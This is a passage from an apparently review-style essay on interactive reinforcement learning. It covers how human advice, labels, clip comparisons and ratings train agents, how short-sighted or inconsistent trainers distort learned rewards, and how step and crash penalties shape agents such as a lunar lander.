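The experiment measured what trainers did, not how well the agents learned. Bignold and colleagues rely on Griffith and colleagues for the claim that advised agents learn faster. But the Advise agents in that work received "right" and "wrong" labels, as did the agents they were compared with, so the comparison shows the benefit of interpreting the same feedback differently. It doesn't show that agents learn more from being told which action to take than from having their actions judged.

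### Eleven advisers and a robot arm

People also differ in how they advise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020), 11 people advised a simulated robot arm that sorted six objects onto two tables by shape and colour. The agent received only small camera images as input and could grab an object, move left, move right or drop what it held. Its reward was 0.4 for each of the first five objects it sorted correctly and 1 for the last, a total of 3. Misplacing an object gave a reward of -1 and ended the episode.

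Before training, every agent filled its memory with the results of 1,000 actions. An unadvised agent chose them all at random. An advised agent chose the first 900 at random, and the trainer chose the last 100, with no time limit for each choice. All agents then practised alone for 300 episodes, learning from samples of their stored experience.

On average, agents advised by people collected 590 points over the 300 episodes, agents advised by an already trained program collected 607, and unadvised agents collected 370. Moreira and colleagues report these as improvements of 59 and 64 per cent. The percentages compare total reward during training, so they mainly reflect how much sooner the advised agents learned, rather than how well the robot sorted once trained.

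The sixth trainer began with wrong advice, and that agent earned less at first. The eighth trainer began with almost perfect advice, but the agent's reward dropped for a while some episodes later. Over all of training, the two agents collected 561 and 630 points. Moreira and colleagues report gains of 111 and 137 per cent, but they measured them against a single unadvised agent that collected only 266 points. Compared with the unadvised average of 370, the gains are about 52 and 70 per cent.

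By the end, all the agents earned similar rewards, including the unadvised one. The sixth trainer's mistakes slowed the agent down but did no lasting damage. One likely reason is that the advice stopped after 100 actions, while the agent continued to learn from the task reward which actions worked. A trainer who repeated the same mistake throughout training would give the agent less chance to recover.

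### Good performers and good advisers

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, asked which artificial agents make good advisers. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way, and could take a shorter or a longer route to do it. Cruz and colleagues trained 100 agents without advice and chose advisers from them. One, a "specialist", nearly always took the shorter route and earned the most reward. Another, a "polymath", had practised both routes about equally and earned less.

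Each adviser then advised 100 new agents on a quarter of their steps. Agents advised by the specialist did only slightly better than agents without an adviser. Agents advised by the polymath learned faster and reached a higher reward. The specialist had hardly visited some states, so it could not give useful advice when a learner reached one. Cederborg and colleagues' simulated Pac-Man trainer had a similar weakness. A person who has only practised the fastest route might also advise poorly once an agent leaves it, but neither experiment tested this in people.

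Cruz and colleagues also varied the percentage of advice that was correct, which they call consistency. Advice that was 80 per cent correct gave results similar to no advice, while 95 per cent gave results similar to perfect advice. Increasing the amount of advice made little difference by comparison, and at 75 per cent consistency, more advice slightly reduced the reward.

Advice needs to be this accurate partly because many wrong actions in the task end the episode with a penalty. With advice on a quarter of the steps and 80 per cent consistency, the agent follows bad advice on one step in 20. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at 95 per cent consistency.

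The learners in these tests also treated each piece of advice as correct, whereas Advise weighs repeated labels against one another and against the agent's experience. Ignoring some advice at random helped when much of it was wrong. With inconsistent advisers, learners that followed only a quarter of the advice did much better than learners that followed all of it. With a perfect adviser, following even a quarter of the advice brought a large gain.

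### Keeping advice for later

With one-off advice, the agent follows the advice and then discards it, so the trainer has to repeat it if the same situation comes up again. With persistent advice, the agent stores the advised action with the state and may take that action again when it returns to the state. The probability that it reuses the advice usually shrinks over time, so that it comes to rely on its own policy.

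An agent rarely encounters exactly the same state twice when the state consists of continuous measurements. Liang and Cruz (2026) found in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* that cart pole agents reused stored advice only 18 times on average if the state had to match exactly. An agent controlling a four-legged robot called Ant never reused any.

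An earlier method, broad-persistent advising, sorts states into clusters and applies advice given in one state to the whole cluster. It reused advice about 6,000 times in cart pole and 142,000 times in Ant. But the standard procedure for choosing the number of clusters gave only two for Ant, whose states are each described by 105 numbers. The method could therefore apply advice for one posture to a very different one.

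Liang and Cruz replaced the clusters with a neural network that compresses the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. They trained it to predict what an expert program would do, so that situations that call for similar actions get similar numbers. When no new advice arrives, the agent looks up the five most similar stored situations. In cart pole it takes a majority vote among their actions, and in tasks with a continuous range of actions it takes the average. If the stored actions differ too much, the agent ignores them.

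In cart pole, this raised the number of reuses to about 28,000, and agents learned faster early in training in all four tasks that Liang and Cruz tried. In Ant, agents learned faster early on with the new method than with the clusters, even though they reused advice less often, so finding suitable advice mattered more than using a lot of it. Liang and Cruz point out that some of the improvement may come from the expert's actions they used to train the network.

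Reusing old advice could also hurt performance. In a pole-balancing task with a continuous range of pushes, agents later lost reward, which Liang and Cruz attributed to averaging advice that didn't fit the situation. For example, averaging a strong push to the left with an equally strong push to the right gives no push, and the check for disagreement may miss milder conflicts. In Ant, reusing advice from less similar situations helped at first but eventually kept the agent from settling on a good policy. Learning also suffered when a tenth of the advice was wrong, because the network finds similar situations without checking whether the stored advice was correct.

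The advisers were programs that gave advice on half of all steps, far more than most people would. Stored advice suits a trainer who is reluctant to wait, because the agent keeps using it after the trainer has left, but the agent also keeps using any mistaken advice.

### A rule about ladders

Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a sensible rule can harm learning. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby at the top. When Golivand and colleagues removed the enemies, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy without help. They then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and learning got much worse. The agent began climbing down ladders so it could climb up again.

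The problem arose because Golivand and colleagues applied the rule by raising the agent's estimate of the value of going up whenever it was on a ladder. Because action values include the value of the next state, this also raised the estimated value of getting onto a ladder. Suppose standing on the upper platform is really worth 6, and the rule raises the value of being on the ladder to 10. At γ = 0.9, stepping back onto the ladder appears to be worth 9, so the agent steps down.

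The advice had become a kind of reward, and the agent had found a positive circuit. Advise would have changed only the probability of going up while the agent was on a ladder, which would have given the agent no reason to go back down. The rule was also too general because it applied equally to a ladder the agent had just climbed.

### Asking when unsure

Golivand and colleagues' main system asks for advice during training instead of receiving rules beforehand. After each round of practice, it finds the state in which the agent's policy is most uncertain and asks the expert what to do there. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

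H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The sum is over the actions a. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 if both have a probability of 0.5, and 0.08 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The agent could ask three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest, a submarine game. The expert could name just an action or also give the reason for it. In Seaquest, for example, the advice might be to go up because oxygen is low. The agent then goes up whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen.

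Golivand and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write rules for good play, then checked how many of those rules each agent's policy followed. The table shows the percentage of rules followed, not game scores. Dashes mark combinations they did not evaluate.

| Advice | Kangaroo, no enemies | Kangaroo with monkeys | Simplified Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Rule given in advance | 100% | 25% | – |
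| Rule given in advance, with reward shaping | 67% | 25% | – |
| On request, action only | – | 75% | 44% |
| On request, action and reason | – | 100% | 75% |

The version without enemies had only three rules and the version with monkeys had four, so one broken rule changes the result by a third or a quarter. The measure also does not reflect the trouble on the ladders, since agents with the rule alone still scored 100 per cent. In the harder games, asking when uncertain helped considerably, and reasons helped further. In Seaquest, agents that received reasons earned 110 points after 300,000 steps, compared with 40 for those that received actions alone.

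These results do not show that asking prevents loops like the one on the ladders, because Golivand and colleagues did not test it in the version without enemies. Their system also still raises the value of the advised action if it isn't already the highest, though only to just above the others.

Erskine and colleagues separated the benefit of feedback from the benefit of choosing when to ask for it. After each episode, their agents requested "right" or "wrong" labels either for randomly chosen actions or for those they were least sure about. In one task, the agents gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The table shows the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the target range.

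| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Questions about uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the feedback itself, and choosing which questions to ask, rather than asking at random, added another 5 to 8 percentage points. In grid games, choosing helped most on maps where every successful route passed through a few narrow gaps. On open maps and in a taxi game, random questions worked almost as well. Erskine and colleagues suggest that an agent with several good routes may be uncertain only because more than one action is fine, so the trainer's answer teaches it little.

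## Learning from comparisons made by short-sighted trainers

Praise, labels and advice apply to single actions. A trainer who compares clips judges a second or two of behaviour at a time, and so sees a little of what an action leads to before judging it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that deep reinforcement learning agents can learn complex tasks from such comparisons, even when the people making them know nothing about the algorithm. But the method assumes that people weigh everything in a clip equally, which a short-sighted trainer may not do.

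### From choices to a reward model

Three processes run at the same time. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the reward model, which here is a neural network. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to the trainer, who chooses one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The system also keeps adjusting the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

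To fit the model, the system needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(clip 2 preferred) = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over all the steps in each clip. The probability depends only on the difference between them. If the totals are equal, it is 0.5. If clip 2 leads by 1, it is 0.73, and if clip 2 leads by 3, it is 0.95. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

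The misfit for each choice is −log of the probability the model assigned to the chosen clip. A probability of 0.27 gives a misfit of 1.31, while 0.95 gives only 0.05. To reduce the misfit, the system raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers those in the other. One choice doesn't show which moment in a clip the trainer liked, but similar moments turn up in many clips, so hundreds of choices can narrow it down.

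In eight simulated control tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons from people nearly matched agents trained with the true task reward. People took three to five seconds over each comparison. The result for each task comes from a single run, and one of the researchers was the trainer in two of the tasks. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward.

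Results in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on people's choices produced a better agent than training on the game's score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to judge. They also found that longer clips generally gave the system more information than shorter ones, but less per frame.

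The comparisons also have to continue throughout training. When a program standing in for the trainer compared only clips from the start of training, agents in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A trainer who loses patience and leaves early could cause the same problem, because the reward model would have no comparisons of the behaviour the agent discovers later.

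### Giving too much weight to the end of a clip

The formula adds up rewards without weighting them, as if trainers didn't care when in a clip something happens. In *B-Pref*, a set of tests for algorithms that learn from comparisons, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) suggest that people may instead remember the end of a clip best. They call this myopic behaviour.

Suppose one three-step clip has rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and another has rewards of 0, 0 and 2. The totals are 3 and 2, so the formula gives a probability of 0.27 that the trainer chooses the second clip. If the trainer instead weights the three steps by 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the totals become 0.75 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.78.

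An agent with a low discount factor is also called myopic, but it would make the opposite choice because it gives less weight to later rewards, whereas a trainer who overweights the end of a clip gives less weight to earlier ones. With γ = 0.5, the weights from the start of the clip are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The totals are then 3 and 0.5, and the probability of choosing the second clip falls to 0.08.

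Lee and colleagues simulated end-weighting by multiplying each reward's weight by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight. They also simulated other trainer faults, one at a time, in two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks.

They published these results as graphs. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests and gave numbers in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. The table shows their results for PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms in B-Pref, with the largest number of comparisons they tried in each task. A score of 1 means that, averaged over training, the agent did as well as an agent with the true reward.

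| Simulated trainer | Walker, 1,000 comparisons | Quadruped, 2,000 | Button press, 20,000 | Sweep into, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Calls similar clips equal | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Skips pairs in which both clips are poor | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Overweights the end of the clip | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Chooses at random according to Bradley-Terry | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
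| Gives the wrong answer one time in ten | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

End-weighting lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. The standard deviations over ten runs were much larger, at 0.13 to 0.28, so the table doesn't show that end-weighting did any harm. With fewer comparisons, end-weighting appeared to lower the score from 0.86 to 0.73 in the quadruped task with 1,000 comparisons, but raise it from 0.28 to 0.47 in the sweeping task with 10,000.

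Wrong answers did far more damage. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains how they differ from the random choices described by the Bradley-Terry formula. A trainer who follows the formula is unreliable mainly when two clips are about equally good, but one who gives the wrong answer one time in ten does so even when one clip is obviously better, and no reward function can account for such answers. To allow for them, Christiano and colleagues assumed that trainers answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so their model never predicts a choice with more than 95 per cent confidence. A similar allowance helped only slightly when Lee and colleagues tried it in the walker task.

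End-weighting may do little harm in these tasks because the agent earns reward at every step, and a walking robot moves in much the same way throughout a clip. End-weighting could matter more when behaviour changes within a clip. If a lander tips over and then rights itself, an end-weighting trainer may prefer that clip to one in which the lander flies level and then wobbles. The reward model would then give some of the credit to tipping over. Neither set of tests included such a task or measured how strongly real people weight the end of a clip.

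Metcalf and colleagues reduced the damage by teaching the reward model about the consequences of actions. They trained part of it to predict the next state from the current state and action, using everything the agent had experienced. This step needs no feedback from the trainer, whose comparisons are then needed only to adjust a simple final layer. With 500 comparisons from the end-weighting trainer, the better of their two versions raised the score from 0.67 to 0.88 in the walker task and from 0.47 to 1.0 in the quadruped task. When one answer in ten was wrong, the quadruped score rose only from 0.48 to 0.64.

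Short-sighted trainers can also give more weight to the end of a clip when they rate clips one at a time. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's simulated errors to trainers who give each clip one of two responses. Its simulated short-sighted trainer gives less weight to the earlier part of a clip when scoring the clip.

### Undervaluing the future

People sometimes undervalue the future inconsistently. Under hyperbolic discounting, someone may choose a reward of 10 now over 15 one step later, yet prefer the 15 when both are delayed by ten more steps.

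An algorithm that assumes a constant discount factor γ can't explain both choices. A reward of 15 is worth more than a reward of 10 one step earlier only if γ is above two-thirds, no matter how far away the two rewards are. The algorithm has to treat one of the choices as a mistake or infer that the rewards have changed.

Even when a trainer's discount factor is constant, an algorithm that assumes too high a value for it can infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 4 in two steps or a reward of 10 in eight. At γ = 0.8, these are worth about 2.6 and 1.7 to the trainer, so the trainer prefers the smaller reward. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 would infer from this preference that the later reward is at most about 4.25, because otherwise the trainer would have preferred it.

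This mistake carries over to other situations because the algorithm has treated the trainer's impatience as information about what the trainer likes. If the robot later has to choose between the larger reward once and the smaller one twice, at about the same distance, it will take the smaller one twice, even though the trainer would have preferred the single reward of 10 to a total of 8.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured the effect of such mistakes using simulated people, who demonstrated behaviour instead of comparing clips. Each had a known reward function and bias. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some had a low discount factor and some discounted hyperbolically. From their behaviour, an algorithm calculated the probability of each reward function in a list of possible ones.

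Researchers in this field usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to choose what is best in the long run and make random errors more often when the options are close in value. In simulations where people were systematically biased, this assumption led to very poor estimates. In some cases, the algorithm would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial guess.

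One test environment, a small icy grid with holes and two rewards, shows how this happens. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the nearer reward because the other is more than four steps away. A noisily rational person would go there only if the nearer reward were nearly as large as the other, so the algorithm, which assumes noisy rationality, infers that it is.

When the algorithm had the correct model of the bias, it often learned more from biased people than from rational ones. Suppose one reward is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person always goes around the hole to the reward of 4, so the algorithm can't learn the value of the nearer reward from their route. A person who looks five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward only if it is worth 1, so the algorithm can infer its value from whether they go there.

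Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was large enough. From the three-step driver's behaviour, the algorithm typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the five-step driver and 0.25 for the seven-step driver, which is no better than chance.

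The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, the algorithm did better than under the noisily rational assumption when it was given the type of bias but not its strength, or when a short planning horizon was confused with a low discount factor. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. They didn't test this on people, and an algorithm learning from a real trainer isn't told in what way that trainer is short-sighted.

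### What behaviour cannot reveal

The trainer who preferred 4 in two steps to 10 in eight had γ = 0.8. A trainer with γ = 0.99 who valued the rewards at 4 and 4.18 would make the same choice. They would also agree at any other pair of distances, because both would wait at most four extra steps for the larger reward. An algorithm therefore cannot determine from choices between these two rewards, however many it observes, whether a trainer is impatient or hardly cares about the difference between the rewards.

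A different question can distinguish the two trainers. If both are asked to choose between the larger reward once and the smaller one twice, with little delay, the impatient trainer takes the larger reward and the other takes the two smaller ones. But researchers can't always ask such a question, and sometimes none exists. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a perfectly rational person behaves the same way under every possible reward function, so observing their behaviour can't reveal which one they have.

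For the same reason, these methods are hard to test on real people. To measure how well an algorithm has inferred a person's reward function, researchers need to know the true one, and working that out from the person's behaviour or statements already requires assumptions about their biases. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for using simulated people.

### Summed reward or regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question whether people judge clips by the sum of the rewards in them. Suppose an agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips each show two steps, starting five steps from the goal. The agent moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, although most people would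 surely prefer the clip where the agent approaches the goal.

Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

V*, the value of a state under the best policy, is −5 at the start in the example. The agent that approaches the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The agent that moves away ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses regret instead of summed reward, with lower regret counting as better, the approaching clip has a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

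Regret also accounts for danger that a clip doesn't show. If a car speeds towards a wall and the clip ends just before the crash, the car hasn't lost any reward yet. A clip in which the car scrapes the wall but escapes has a lower sum of rewards, yet much less regret.

A clip's regret is the negative sum of its actions' advantages. These advantages are measured against the best policy, not the agent's current policy as in COACH, so a trainer who judges by regret doesn't become stricter as the agent improves.

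The two models assume different amounts of foresight. Under the summed-reward model, the trainer ignores what happens after the clip ends. Under the regret model, the trainer can tell what the best behaviour would have been and how good the final state is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when trainers know little about the task. In mountain car, a trainer with foresight prefers a clip of the car rolling back to build up speed. A short-sighted trainer prefers a clip of the car trying to drive straight to the flag, and a regret-based algorithm would treat this preference as evidence that driving straight at the flag is the best policy.

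Knox and colleagues collected comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk to see which model fits people better. In their task, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. It gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains or loses smaller amounts for coins, roadblocks and different road surfaces. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions learned with it from those choices led to better policies.

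People therefore seem to look beyond the end of a clip, at least in a simple task the researchers had taught them. The vehicle's moves had predictable outcomes, so participants could easily see where a route led. Knox and colleagues also think people can judge either by results or by the quality of decisions, and that instructions may influence which they do.

Knox and colleagues also proved that choices based on summed reward can leave out information that the agent needs. Adding the same number to the reward for every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one the trainer chooses. But if the agent in the example gained a point per step instead of losing one, its best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. The trainer would make the same choices between equally long clips under both reward functions, so a reward model that fits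 those choices perfectly may still create a positive circuit. In grid tasks that end at a goal, the summed-reward model did extremely badly with both human and simulated choices unless Knox and colleagues corrected for this.

Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. In their control tasks, a robot that fell over received a penalty instead of ending the episode.

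Comparing clips by summed reward can also hide whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 points and losing 10, and the alternative is a safe option worth 0. The gamble is worth taking on average, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A trainer who always picks the clip with more reward gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. A trainer who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

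If each clip has only one step, comparisons based on summed reward also can't be used to infer the trainer's discount factor, because the clip contains no later reward to discount. Regret depends on the discount factor even for a single step, because it includes the value of the next state. Knox and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons that follow regret, an algorithm can always find a reward function with the same best policies as the trainer's. The proof doesn't cover trainers who misjudge what the best behaviour is.

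### Ratings from real people

A trainer comparing two bad clips can call them equal but can't say that both are bad. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) therefore asked people to rate one clip at a time, on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings and doesn't assume that they are evenly spaced.

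At each training step, R4 takes one clip from each rating class and ranks them by the return the reward model predicts. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. For example, if the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so R4 uses a smoothed version to find which small changes to the model would reduce the error.

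Eight people took part in the study. Seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a hopping one-legged robot. Each person gave 100 ratings per task. They could choose how many rating classes to use, and used between four and 12. Some used a class for only one clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar task reward, so they were either judging something the task reward didn't measure or judging inconsistently.

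Despite these differences, agents learned faster and earned more task reward with R4 than with an earlier rating method (p < 0.006 in both tasks). R4 did only slightly worse with people's ratings than with simulated ones. The study compared two ways of learning from the same ratings, so it doesn't show whether people teach better by rating clips than by comparing them.

Researchers disagree about whether people find it easier to compare clips or to score them. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, especially in control tasks. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by White and colleagues in which people found rating less effort than comparing, and did it more successfully. R4 avoids one weakness of scores, because ratings give an order whether a person uses four classes or 12. But it still relies on each person applying the same standard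 from the first clip to the last.

That may have been reasonable here because participants rated a fixed set of clips, rather than an agent that was improving as they watched. Ji and Chen dealt with changing standards by comparing only scores that a trainer gave close together in time. For training with live feedback, Kharyal and colleagues let the rating classes change. Several classes separate the poor clips at first, then merge into one as better clips appear. They tested this only with simulated ratings, where R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods in three of six walking, running and standing tasks.

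R4 also assumes that raters give more weight to the start of a clip than the end, because it discounts later rewards when it calculates the clip's return. A rater who remembers the end best does the opposite. The study didn't measure how raters weighted different parts of a clip.

Kharyal and colleagues asked participants to rate how demanding the work was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.05 for overall workload and 1.71 for feeling hurried. These raters were under little pressure. People who had to judge thousands of clips might become less careful, but few experiments could show whether they do. According to a 2025 review by Muslimani and Taylor, researchers had tested fewer than half of the comparison-based algorithms published from 2012 to 2024 with people other than themselves.

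## Reaching the goal fast or behaving stably

A trainer who judges every clip with full foresight and prefers quicker finishes can still produce an agent that crashes. Whether this happens depends on the penalty for a wasted step relative to the penalty for a failure. Small differences in these penalties can change which policy is best.

### A short risky route and a long safe one

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes. The short one takes 10 steps, but the agent fails on the last step one time in ten. The long one takes 20 steps, and the agent never fails. The agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and nothing for failing. With no discounting and no penalty for steps, the average reward is 90 for the short route and 100 for the long one, so the agent should take the long one.

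If each step subtracts c points, the short route is worth 90 − 10c and the long one 100 − 20c. The short route saves ten steps but gives up 10 points of expected reward, so it is better whenever c is greater than 1. A trainer who would give up more than 1 point to save a step should therefore want the agent to take the risk.

Discounting can have the same effect without any step cost. The long route reaches the goal ten steps later, which multiplies the value of the reward by a further γ¹⁰. The short route is better when γ¹⁰ is less than 0.9, that is, when γ is below about 0.9895.

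| Discount factor | Cost per step | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 75.0 | 68.1 |

The best route changes between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.98, settings a programmer might consider nearly the same. It also depends on how long each step lasts. If the agent acts ten times as often, the routes take 100 and 200 steps, and the short one is better for any γ below about 0.9989. A programmer who picks γ for computational convenience can therefore produce an agent that takes risks to save time, even if the trainer doesn't care about speed.

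A penalty for failure makes the short route less attractive. If failing carries a 100-point penalty, as crashing does in Gymnasium's lunar lander, the short route is worth only 80 points before step penalties. It is then the better route only if the penalty per step is more than 2 points or, without step penalties, if γ is below about 0.978.

### When an early crash pays

Step penalties can also reward an agent for failing quickly. Suppose a lander loses 1 point per step, gains nothing extra for landing, and loses nothing extra for crashing. Without discounting, a crash at step 10 scores −10 and a successful landing at step 200 scores −200, so the agent does better to crash. Landing at step 200 would score higher only if the crash penalty were more than 190 points. The standard mountain car task has the same step penalty, but the car can't crash, so it can end an episode early only by reaching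 the flag.

A reward model fitted to comparisons could have this fault even if the trainer would never prefer a crash to a landing. Suppose the trainer always picks the quicker of two landings and the quicker of two crashes. A model that subtracts 1 point per step and gives no other reward fits all these choices. The trainer must also compare slow landings with quick crashes before the choices show that landing deserves a large reward of its own.

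Published rewards for self-driving cars have a similar weakness. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the returns that nine reward functions from earlier research would give two cars. One car drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination, and the other stayed parked. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

They also calculated how many crashes each reward function would tolerate before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway loses 10 and staying parked earns 0. Driving is then better than parking as long as more than one trip in 11 succeeds. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues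 estimated for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

A heavy crash penalty can cause the opposite problem, because an agent that still drives badly may learn that staying still earns the most reward. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. Researchers wrote all of these rewards, so the results show how easily they can set a crash penalty too low, but not what happens when a trainer prefers speed.

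### What people look for in a clip

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 12 people how they compare robot movements. Most knew little about robotics. Each compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin, then watched a recording of the session and explained their choices.

All 12 participants put either safety or efficiency first. Efficiency included speed, time and the length of the robot's path, while safety included collisions and how close the can came to danger. Participants paid less attention to the quality of the movement, such as its smoothness and how the robot held the can, but six mentioned smoothness when they explained their choices, and three mentioned stability. People like these may notice that an arm is slow before they notice that it is jerky, though many notice both.

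People don't judge clips of robots only by whether the robot succeeds. *RoboArena* (2025), in which evaluators compare policies on real robots, reports that evaluators' preferences disagreed with their own partial-success scores in 11 per cent of comparisons. *RoboGrade* (2026) found that reviewers gave speed as one reason for their preferences. It also had two people compare 200 pairs of robot videos, and they sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events. A rater can therefore choose the faster clip without noticing that the robot nearly failed.

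In the lunar lander task, one expert clearly favoured speed. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), this expert, one of the paper's authors, compared 148 pairs of clips without seeing any scores. Between two successful landings, the expert preferred the more efficient one, such as the faster one. Between two failures, the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one, because the quick crash saved fuel. Both preferences are sensible, but a reward that only penalised time and fuel would produce the same rankings, so the comparisons between landings and crashes are needed to show that landing matters.

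### Tuning a lander's reward

Muslimani and colleagues used the expert's choices to test whether a measure of agreement helps people design rewards. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares the expert's ranking of each pair of clips with the ranking that a reward function gives. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, and there are no ties, the score is

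(P − Q) / (P + Q).

It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other 3 scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

The 11 participants all used reinforcement learning in their work or research. They watched 15 of the expert's pairs and then adjusted the weights of the eight parts of the lander's reward. All could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents with each person's final reward and tested them in 125 episodes.

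Agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of episodes when the designer had seen the score and 20 per cent when the designer had not (p = 0.042). People who saw the score also found the work less demanding, with an average workload rating of 2.8 compared with 4.1 (p = 0.018). Landing rates varied widely in both groups. Four of the five people who did not see the score designed rewards with which agents never landed on the pad, and one of those rewards gave 20 points for crashing. The fifth person's agents landed on the pad 99 per cent of the time. Among the six who saw the score, the rates were 0, 17, 60, 99, 100 and 100 per cent.

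A reward that agreed well with the expert didn't always produce a good lander. One reward with an agreement score of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while another with a score of 0.62 produced one every time. A reward can rank the available clips well and still favour behaviour that none of them shows.

The study does not show whether the expert's preference for speed made landings less stable. Muslimani and colleagues counted an episode as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad, and they did not report how long the descents took or how hard the landers came down. When they fitted reward models directly to the expert's 148 choices, agents landed on the pad in 50 per cent of episodes with the usual fitting method and 70 per cent with a new one, but the difference was not significant. Agents trained with the lander's standard reward landed on the pad in 100 per cent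 of episodes.

A lander can also become too cautious without a cautious trainer. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) trained landers from a person's comparisons of clips, using 15 minutes of the person's time. In two of three runs, the lander learned only to hover, because it never produced clips that the person could use to teach it to land. Landers that learned by imitation did come down, but they often crashed or missed the target.

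### Judging what the agent can manage

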